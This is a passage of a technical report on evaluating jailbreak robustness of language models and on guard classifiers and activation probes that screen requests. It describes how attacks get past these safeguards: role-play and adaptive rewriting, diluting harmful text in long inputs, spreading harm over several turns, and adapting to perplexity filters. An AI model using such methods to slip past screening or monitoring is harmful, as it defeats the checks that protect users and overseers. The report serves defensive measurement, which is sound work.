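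The models most reliably refused plain requests about violent crime and weapons, but attacks weakened those refusals the most. Under attack, all 11 categories were between 14.78% and 22.66%. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen a thirteenfold difference between violent crime and sexual content, but not that attacks nearly eliminated it.

The gap also varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models (up to 31 billion weights), so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero to bring the overall average to 7.57. Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

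A negative gap can arise when a model recognises the form of a jailbreak and refuses on that basis. Suppose a model answers 15% of plain requests unsafely. Under attack, it recognises half the prompts as jailbreaks and refuses them regardless of content, but treats the rest like plain requests. Its unsafe rate falls to 7.5%, a gap of −7.5 points, although it is no better at recognising harm. Claude v1.3 behaved somewhat like this in 2023, when it refused even a harmless question inside a role-play prompt.

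A negative gap has other possible causes. The model may misunderstand a disguised request and reply with something harmless, give a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge cannot read, or actually be robust. Chance could also produce a small negative gap, since a rate of 11% measured on 264 plain requests has a margin of error of about 4 points. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Applying the same attacks to harmless requests would be a useful check. If a model refused those too, it would be reacting to the form of the prompt, and its better score would come with more over-refusal for users.

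An earlier version of the benchmark, v0.5, reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The drop to 7.57 points in the new version is not evidence that models have become safer, because the new version uses different models, seeds, attacks and judges. The choice of models alone could account for much of the change. If the new version had tested five small models and three large ones, and each group's average gap had stayed the same, the overall gap would have been about 13 points.

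The judge adds further uncertainty. On answers with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark as a whole, because at 37.9% even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9% unsafe, about twice the rate that the benchmark found under attack. The measured error rates are therefore of little use for correcting the results. The labelled set was also narrow. Its 859 answers came from attacks based on just 15 seeds, and one person labelled most of the answers.

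Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare models, because many of its errors affect all models alike. That is less certain for models that answer in very different styles. The benchmark left out closed models, multi-turn conversations, and agents with tools, so it did not test some of the settings where other studies have found the worst failures.

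### Whether results carry over to another training run

Evaluators usually test one finished model and attribute the result to its training data and methods. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by training 150 small models with a billion weights each.

The study used 25 mixtures of pretraining data. For each mixture, it used three models that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Each model then went through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

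To compare two models, they calculated the correlation between these records. A correlation of 1 would mean the models' failure rates rose and fell together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 would mean one model's failures didn't help predict the other's.

| Difference between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the examples after pretraining | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
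| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed made a much bigger difference than also changing the data. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed did not fully reproduce its weaknesses. The repeated runs had an average correlation of only 0.844 with the original and each other, probably because tiny differences in hardware arithmetic accumulate during training.

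The effect on attack rankings was larger still. The researchers compared 91 attack templates on each model. The same template ranked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the later training examples, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, it fell behind on the second model about a quarter of the time.

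Developers build regression tests from old attacks. If a company gives an existing base model a little more safety training, those attacks will probably still target its weak spots. But if the company pretrains a new model, even on the same data, the most effective attack may be one that barely worked before.

Pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the later seed, although these estimates are rough. An evaluator can therefore use a suite to learn something about a dataset if they test several models trained on it. Comparisons that used only one model per dataset ranked two datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

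All of these models had learned to refuse from the same safety data. Chang and colleagues then replaced those 110,800 examples with the same number from other public sources. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The main finding therefore holds only when the safety training stays fixed.

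Almost all of the drop came from WildJailbreak prompts. On these, the correlation between models with different safety data was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on HarmBench's jailbreaks. The original safety data had included almost 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Changing the safety data therefore changed which prompts broke the models mainly where the test prompts resembled the original training examples.

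The result also bears on Angell and colleagues' suggestion that jailbreaks exploit shared representations. Models with the same pretraining but different safety data had similar weaknesses on HarmBench, as that explanation predicts. On WildJailbreak the choice of safety examples mattered much more, so both explanations may be partly right.

Training on WildJailbreak did not make the models safer overall. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models with the replacement data failed to refuse less often than the originals, 25% of the time compared with 49%, according to the automatic judge. The correlations show which prompts break a model more often than others, not how safe the model is. The lesson for developers is that a test drawn from the same source as the training data mostly measures what the model learned from that source, and a held-out evaluation on another source can give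 quite different results.

These results come from very small models, and the safety-data experiment used just one replacement dataset. Larger models with more safety training might differ less from run to run. The experiments also measured refusals rather than how harmful the answers were, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. The average failure rate was 52.8% by the judge's labels and 27.8% after correction against human labels. However, the effect of the pretraining run also appeared with a second judge and in human labels for four of the models.

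### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed suite uses prompts prepared before testing begins. The MLCommons benchmark sends each prompt once, in a separate conversation, and does not use the reply to adapt later prompts. Some of the attack techniques it draws on normally refine a prompt by querying the target model repeatedly, but the team refined its prompts on other models and relied on them working on the target too. The comparison of 150 models suggests that this approach can miss a new model's worst weakness.

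An adaptive attacker uses the model's replies to decide what to try next, at the simplest by dropping methods that fail. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several other categories, including encodings, did so only 12% to 15% of the time. An attacker who noticed this and used only role play would succeed about twice as often as the overall average of 18.65%.

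A more capable attacker learns from each refusal. Golchin and Wetter fed failed requests back to the model that had rewritten them and asked for new versions. The average success rate rose from 79.10% to 91.60% on HarmBench by the fifth version, and from 87.54% to 96.47% on AdvBench by the third. Some of that increase must come from having more tries, which also gave the judge more chances to make a mistake.

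Simply repeating a harmful request can be an effective attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an old and fairly cautious model, 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times each. Their language-model judge rated at least one answer successful for half of the requests. The number of tries also affects how attacks compare. On one model, a rewording attack beat a fictional-scenario attack by 32 points in the original set-up. When the researchers limited both to five answers per request, which also meant simplifying the search used for rewording, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

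Researchers broke most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to them, although attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests. A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks because its designers knew about those attacks, or because the attacks were not suited to breaking it.

Adaptive tests cost more than static ones, and their results depend on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. When an adaptive attack fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may have been weak. This also makes it hard for two teams that attack different models to compare their results. An adaptive test is therefore much more informative if the testers report how many tries they had, how long they spent, what access they had to the system and which approaches they abandoned. They should also report how often the plain request succeeds in the same number of tries, so readers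 can tell how much the adaptation added.

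## Classifiers and probes that screen requests

A screening classifier can stop a harmful request that the model would otherwise answer. But it also learns from labelled examples, so it can be accurate on familiar inputs and still miss harmful requests that are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs that researchers have studied most closely are prompts from sources the classifier never trained on and prompts far longer than its training examples.

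### How a guard classifier and a probe learn

A guard classifier usually starts as a pretrained language model, which can already read many languages and formats. The developer adds a small output layer, the classification head, which produces a single number s for each prompt. A sigmoid function then converts s into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each training prompt has a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The penalty for a wrong score is the binary cross-entropy:

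loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A harmful prompt that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence. The classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) have this design and were trained on AEGIS 2.0, a public safety dataset. Some other guard models have no special head and output the word "safe" or "unsafe".

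Developers can turn an existing model into a guard without retraining all of it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) froze the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, added small components called adapters, and trained them for three passes over the data. It built three versions of the guard, each from a different labelled dataset. This takes little compute, but each version learns one team's definition of harm and way of collecting prompts.

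A probe learns in the same way but is much smaller. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

s = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the prompt (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b. The language model already computes x, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

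### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, a set of examples they kept separate from both training and testing:

weighted error = Σ (w_i × error_i) / Σ w_i

They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Suppose one threshold wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of the security questions, and misses 30% of attacks. Its weighted error is (50 + 20 + 150) / 57, or about 3.9%. A lower threshold might wrongly flag 4% of ordinary requests and 20% of the security questions but miss only 15% of attacks, for a weighted error of about 5.5%. The first threshold has the lower weighted error even though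 it misses twice as many attacks.

The weights made a large difference. In an earlier version of the work, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the design the researchers eventually selected missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%.

Another way to set the threshold is to fix the false positive rate in advance, for example by flagging at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes a stricter method that sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every harmful example in that dataset, but may miss other attacks. A single mislabelled example with a very low score could also make the system block nearly everything.

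Whichever method a developer uses, the threshold suits only traffic that resembles the validation data.

### Learning the source of a prompt

Suppose every email in a training set comes from an archive of ordinary office mail, and every role-play prompt comes from a collection of jailbreaks. A classifier can label all of them correctly by distinguishing emails from role play, without learning anything about harm. It will also do well on test prompts from the same two sources. But on prompts from elsewhere, it may flag a harmless story and miss an attack hidden in an email.

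To find out how much this matters, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one for testing, which left 17. Six of these were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so any feature that identified one of these eleven datasets also revealed whether its prompts were malicious.

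In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is instead a series of held-out evaluations, each with one whole dataset kept out of training. If D is the full collection and D_i is one dataset in it, the result for D_i is

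LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i)

Here f_{D∖D_i} is a classifier trained on everything except D_i, and the metric is a measure such as accuracy.

Fomin's main measure was AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on unseen datasets. Given 1,000 random pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, it would misrank about 4 in cross-validation and 88 on unseen datasets. Across four models from three families, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

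Some of the drop may come from the way Fomin combined the results. Each unseen dataset had its own classifier, and scores from the 17 classifiers may be on slightly different scales, which could lower an AUC calculated from all of them together. Accuracy on individual datasets, which avoids this problem, also fell, but by very different amounts. It dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection of injections and jailbreaks, and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

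The probe correctly passed 99.2% of ordinary office emails from the Enron archive when it had trained on that archive, but only 82.6% when it had not. This may be because most of the emails left in its training data contained attacks.

Results on one model were also a poor guide to results on another. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of an unseen set of injections hidden in tool responses, while those on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

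### Which features were shortcuts

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, that are easier to interpret. Fomin then checked whether the classifier still relied on each feature when one dataset was missing from training. If w_j is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

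r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.125, so its apparent connection with harm depended largely on that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which included 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

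Some shortcuts identified a dataset's source, for instance by its email formatting. Others were harder to spot because they were active in several datasets and much more common in malicious prompts. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time using these features and 89.1% using ordinary activations. The divergence between the datasets is large, in Ben-David and colleagues' terms. However, removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop in performance.

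Seven standard fixes also did little:

| Fix | Change on unseen datasets, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalising information that reveals the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
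| Removing the shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions that identified datasets is the most informative of these fixes. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect (−0.02 points), so the dataset directions must also have carried some information about harm. Removing them improved performance by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on the injections in tool responses. Fomin tried only a moderate range of settings, so better-tuned versions of these fixes might work.

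Leaving one dataset out of training can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in. For example, requests from AdvBench and HarmBench produce very similar activations. The classifiers labelled 71.1% of the requests correctly when Fomin left out one of these datasets at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out.

Existing guard models also tended to do best on the type of input they were built for. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Deepset's prompt injection detector caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Fomin's probe did better overall on jailbreaks and injections, though Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

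### A high AUC can hide missed attacks

AUC covers every threshold, but a deployed classifier uses only one, and it usually has to allow very few false positives. David and Fomin (2026) therefore also reported the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate in *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up on three open models. They left out each of 13 datasets in turn and tested whether it helped to add a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at that point, and the system then discarded the instruction, so the answer to the user did not change.

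The table shows results for Gemma-4-12B on four unseen datasets.

| Unseen dataset | AUC, no instruction | Attacks caught, no instruction | AUC, with instruction | Attacks caught, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 98.0% | 21.0% | 99.3% | 83.7% |
| HarmBench | 85.1% | 16.8% | 92.1% | 62.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 96.0% | 7.8% | 97.4% | 35.3% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 83.2% | 2.2% | 91.6% | 3.8% |

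On WildJailbreak, the false negative rate was 92.2% despite an AUC of 96.0%. Most attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but the threshold has to be high enough that only 1% of harmless prompts are flagged. If even a few per cent of harmless prompts have very high scores, that threshold can be above the scores of nearly all the attacks.

The instruction raised AUC by up to about 4 points on average, and meaningless labels such as "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The real labels helped more at the 1% false positive rate on Llama and Gemma, but not on Qwen. The probe on Qwen caught 14.9% of the password attacks without the instruction and 0.5% with it, so a developer would have to test the instruction on each model. All the prompts used a chat format, so the gains may not carry over to agents.

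Guard models can also learn misleading cues from the way developers create training answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) explains that developers often get their harmless answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and their harmful answers from models without safety training. A guard may then learn that any answer with refusal wording is harmless, whatever else it contains. Guards trained on AEGIS 2.0, or on a dataset derived from it, were much less vulnerable to this mistake.

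### How long inputs dilute a signal

Kramár and colleagues' probes screened requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber misuse. Their training set included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 spread over several turns, and no long inputs. To test the probes on long inputs, the researchers combined short harmless requests with computer code, making prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). They built long attacks in a similar way.

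The table gives false negative rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The researchers selected the "windowed" probe design for further experiments.

| Type of attack | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Attention probe, long training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 9.40% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 1.34% | 6.06% |
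| Several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 29.34% | 13.51% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 3.33% | 8.74% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 35.50% | 20.65% |

The first probe scores every token and takes the mean:

s = (1/n) × Σ_j (w · x_j)

Averaging token scores works when the harmful request makes up much of the prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (200 − 50) / 100 = 1.5, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it is (200 − 99,950) / 100,000, or about −1, because the harmful tokens have the same scores but are only 0.05% of the tokens averaged.

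An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. That helped with existing jailbreaks, but the probe still missed 87.88% of long attacks because hundreds of thousands of other tokens outweighed the few harmful ones, which got only slightly more weight each.

The windowed probe avoids this by averaging over only ten neighbouring tokens at a time. It calculates a weighted average for each window and uses the highest one as the score for the whole prompt:

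s = max_t [Σ_{j in window t} (α_j × v_j) / Σ_{j in window t} α_j]

Here v_j is the score of token j, α_j is its attention weight, and t is the position where the window ends. The real probe does this with ten sets of weights. In the example, a window inside the harmful passage averages +4 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000.

### What taking the maximum costs

Using the maximum score also makes false positives more likely on long prompts. If each passage in a harmless prompt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 10 passages has about a 0.1% chance of a false positive. With 10,000 passages, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

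Kramár and colleagues' results show how large this cost can be. When they trained a linear probe in the usual way but then scored each prompt by the maximum of a running average, the probe missed far fewer attacks than one that took the mean. False positives rose sharply:

| Error rate | Mean of all tokens | Maximum of a running average |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 5.41% |
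| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% |

The windowed probe was a much better compromise, with false positives on 1.23% of harmless long prompts and 11.48% of harmless security conversations. Another design that relied on maxima flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The researchers had set its threshold on validation data without long inputs, so it did not account for the extra chances of a false alarm in a long prompt.

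Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data also worked. The probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. The windowed probe achieved similar results from short examples alone. Its weighted error on the test data was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained with long inputs.

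Better designs and long training examples helped much less against attacks spread over several turns. Both the windowed probe and the probe trained on long examples still missed more than a quarter of them. A harmful passage in a long document has much the same wording as a short attack, so a probe can find it by searching small pieces. In a conversation that gradually becomes malicious, the harm may depend on how the turns fit together, and a ten-token window may contain nothing suspicious.

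### Guard models have the same problem

A guard model can miss a harmful passage in a long text even though it reads the whole prompt as a language model. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short labelled examples inside neutral Wikipedia text and gave the result to 15 guard models. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful examples that the guards caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. Their accuracy on harmless examples hardly changed.

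| Guard model | Harmful examples caught, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.14% | 25.86% | 14.50% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% |

Chen and colleagues also filled whole prompts with copies of the same harmful example to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection then fell by only 18 percentage points, from 85.41% to 67.50%. So most of the loss came from dilution, although length alone also reduced detection.

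The researchers also found dilution inside six of the guards. A language model distributes a fixed total of attention across the text it reads. As the neutral text grew, attention to the harmful passage at the point of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the guards' outputs shifted away from "unsafe". When the researchers restricted these guards to the harmful passage and the surrounding template, detection on longer prompts rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Restricting them to the same amount of random neutral text instead lowered detection to 24.0%, so the improvement did not come from shortening the prompt.

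Chen and colleagues tried two fixes that needed no retraining. Chunking splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one, and flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. Attention sharpening strengthens the focus of a small set of the guard's attention components that the researchers had found to respond to harmful passages. They chose settings for both methods based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or an answer.

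The table shows averages for six guards on examples the researchers had not used to choose the settings. F1 combines the share of harmful examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are harmful.

| Method | F1 | False positive rate | Text processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.86% | 16.92% | 1× |
| Chunking | 82.03% | 29.40% | 2.94× |
| Attention sharpening | 76.41% | 21.94% | 1.76× |

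Judging by the F1 scores, chunking raised the share of harmful examples caught from a little over half to more than 80%. Detection also rose for two kinds of long attack that the researchers had not used to choose the settings, from 73.59% to 100% for one and from 65.00% to 81.25% for the other. Guards that already handled long text well gained little.

Chunking has the same drawback as taking a maximum over windows. At the greatest length, splitting texts into 512-word pieces produced false positives on 34.93% of harmless examples, and 64-word pieces produced them on 75.45%. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer, because some of the harmless examples came from test sets designed to look harmful. It might also produce more, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia passage that a group of guards flagged. Real documents contain such passages, and with chunking a single one is enough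 to block the whole text.

### Combining a probe with a language model

A cascade runs a probe, which takes little compute, on every request and uses a language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. The system allows a request if the score is at or below a threshold τ₁, blocks it if the score is at or above a higher threshold τ₂, and sends anything in between to the language model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also pair a probe with a classifier that takes more compute.

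In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a cascade of the windowed probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Their paper gives the share of requests that went to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the lower figure fits the saving better. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

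A cascade can improve accuracy because its two parts make different mistakes. The windowed probe missed 2.41% of existing jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.74%, but Flash did better on conversations and automated red teaming. However, Flash can't correct the probe when the probe gives an unfamiliar attack a confidently low score, because the system then allows the request without sending it to Flash. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could send such requests for review, but only if it flagged them as unfamiliar.

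### What automated red teaming still got through

For the automated red-teaming test, another Gemini model rewrote each short attack as part of a narrative. Rewriting could have made some requests harmless, so the researchers counted an attack only if the answer was at least as harmful as one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

The windowed probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. Another probe missed only 3.94%, but it flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts and 70.49% of harmless security conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

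Their red teaming was also fairly simple. They first built an attacker that learned from its failures over ten turns, but it did no better than repeating its first step, so they used a single turn. A more capable attacker might have found more gaps. The study covered only requests about cyber misuse. The probes read only the inputs, so they could not catch harm that first appeared in the model's answer.

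### A newer probe trained on more varied data

By November 2026 developers were training probes on far more data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI, the developer of the model Beam, trained on over a million labelled pieces of agent conversations. The data came from real use, outside suppliers and an automated red teamer that could respond to refusals and go back to try another approach. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so earlier messages can affect later scores.

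A language model labelled each request, action or explanation separately. This let the probe learn, for example, that a harmful request and the refusal that follows it need different labels. The researchers then set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and tested the probe on several kinds of data:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful pieces of new conversations from the same sources | 93.1% caught |
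| Isolated harmful requests from an outside benchmark | 78.7% caught |
| Harmless conversations from the same sources | 5.44% flagged |
| Harmless requests from the outside benchmark | 5.73% flagged |
| Ordinary coding sessions from an outside dataset | 0.56% flagged |

The probe's false negative rate was about three times as high on the outside benchmark, 21.3% compared with 6.9%. The format may explain some of the difference, because the probe was trained mainly on long agent conversations and the benchmark contains single requests. Alfano and colleagues also found real-use data harder than their own synthetic conversations. Detection declined as the preceding text grew longer, but the conversations also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

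The 93.1% figure leaves out many of the hardest cases because the researchers did not label or score any piece that the labelling model could not classify as harmful or harmless. Dual-use requests are probably overrepresented among these pieces. The probe also learned from the labelling model's decisions, so it could repeat that model's mistakes and still score well against its labels.

The researchers also replayed attacks that an adaptive red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan had used against Beam. With attacks counted as blocked if the probe flagged them by the end of the response, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Gray Swan had supplied some of the training data, so its attacks may have partly resembled that data.

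At least one recorded attack succeeded for 77 of the 88 harmful goals without the probe, and for 16 with it. The attacking agent never received feedback from the probe, so the test does not measure how well the probe would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

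## Measuring coverage and estimating the remaining risk

A developer who has fixed every known failure still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and that depends on failures nobody has found yet. A benchmark score describes only the prompts in the benchmark. To estimate the remaining risk, researchers measure how unusual an input is, calculate what a test could have missed, forecast failures from small samples, or time how long experts take to break the system. Most of these methods work only if future inputs resemble past ones.

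### Distance from known data

One way to look for gaps in coverage is to measure how far new inputs are from the training examples. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A developer can compare each new prompt with its nearest neighbour in the safety data and have people label the prompts with the lowest similarity first.

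A prompt's distance from the safety training examples in embedding space is a poor guide to its danger. A question about a rare beetle may be far from all of them and still be harmless. An intruder's request to test "my own server" may be almost identical to a legitimate one, so distance may not separate the two. If the embedding model does not capture the meaning of text in a given encoding, the position it gives to that text also means little.

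Another approach is to measure how rare a prompt's word sequences are. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability that token b follows token a is

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

Here C(a, b) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(a) is the number of times a occurs. The researchers added one to each pair's count so that an unseen pair would not have a probability of zero. They then slid a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, along each prompt and calculated its perplexity:

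perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

If every pair has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If six pairs have that probability and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is only 1,000. The filter rejects a prompt if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text stays below.

This filter stopped almost all the gibberish-like prompts that two automated search attacks produced, so the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter. Across ten open models, the stronger attack succeeded 89% of the time without the filter, and its adapted version succeeded 82% of the time with it. The filter helped most on Llama2-7b, where the rate fell from 82% to 63%. On that model, the original attack relied heavily on word pairs that never occurred in the reference text, while the adapted version used common ones.

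Fluent attacks were not the most dangerous in these tests. An attack in which a language model rewrites the request in natural language succeeded 13% of the time, with or without the filter. A prompt's rarity therefore indicates whether it looks like ordinary text, but not how likely the attack is to succeed. A plain lie about having permission would pass the filter easily.

### What a clean test can rule out

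Suppose a model withstands all 3,000 prompts in a test (an illustration, like the other figures for this test). Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a test of 3,000 prompts produces no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 0.1%. If the rate were higher, a test of this size would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million similar requests, and the limit doesn't apply to requests unlike those in the test.

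The lowest rate of a behaviour that a test can reliably detect falls in proportion to the size of the test. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 public conversations. A sample of that size had a 95% chance of including at least one example of any behaviour that occurred in 0.003% of cases.

The overall limit can be low even when the evidence about particular kinds of prompt is weak. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts were long conversations, the upper limit for long conversations alone would be 9.5%. For an attacker who preferred long conversations, that would be the relevant limit rather than the overall 0.1%.

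Near-duplicates also make the limit look lower than it is. If a model refused all 520 AdvBench requests, the limit would be 0.57%, but it would be 1.4% if calculated from only the 207 requests that Golchin and Wetter kept. Unsafe answers that the judge misses raise the limit too. If the judge misses 16.4% of them, as the MLCommons judge did on its labelled set, the limit for 3,000 prompts rises from 0.10% to 0.12%.

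OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra system card a few days after publication. In a note on its alignment tests, the company said that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Estimating unseen kinds of attack

A developer with a record of successful attacks can estimate how many future ones will be of a new kind. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking. An analyst sorts n attacks into families and counts the families that contain only one attack, f₁. Then

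share of the next attacks that will come from new families ≈ f₁ / n

If 1,000 successful attacks include 40 families seen only once, about 4% of the next successful attacks should come from families the developer has never seen.

An analyst can see why this works by removing each attack from the record in turn and checking whether its family still appears among the other 999. It does for 960 of the attacks, but the remaining 40 were the only members of their families, so each would have looked new. This resembles leave-one-dataset-out testing, except that the analyst leaves out one attack at a time.

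The estimate depends on how the analyst defines a family. If one analyst groups all role-play attacks together and another separates them by character and setting, the second will find more families with a single member and predict more novelty from the same record. A type of attack that monitoring misses also adds nothing to f₁, however common it is.

The 4% is a share of future attacks, so it does not measure how many unseen families exist or how much harm they could do. It is also valid only if attackers keep drawing from the same distribution.

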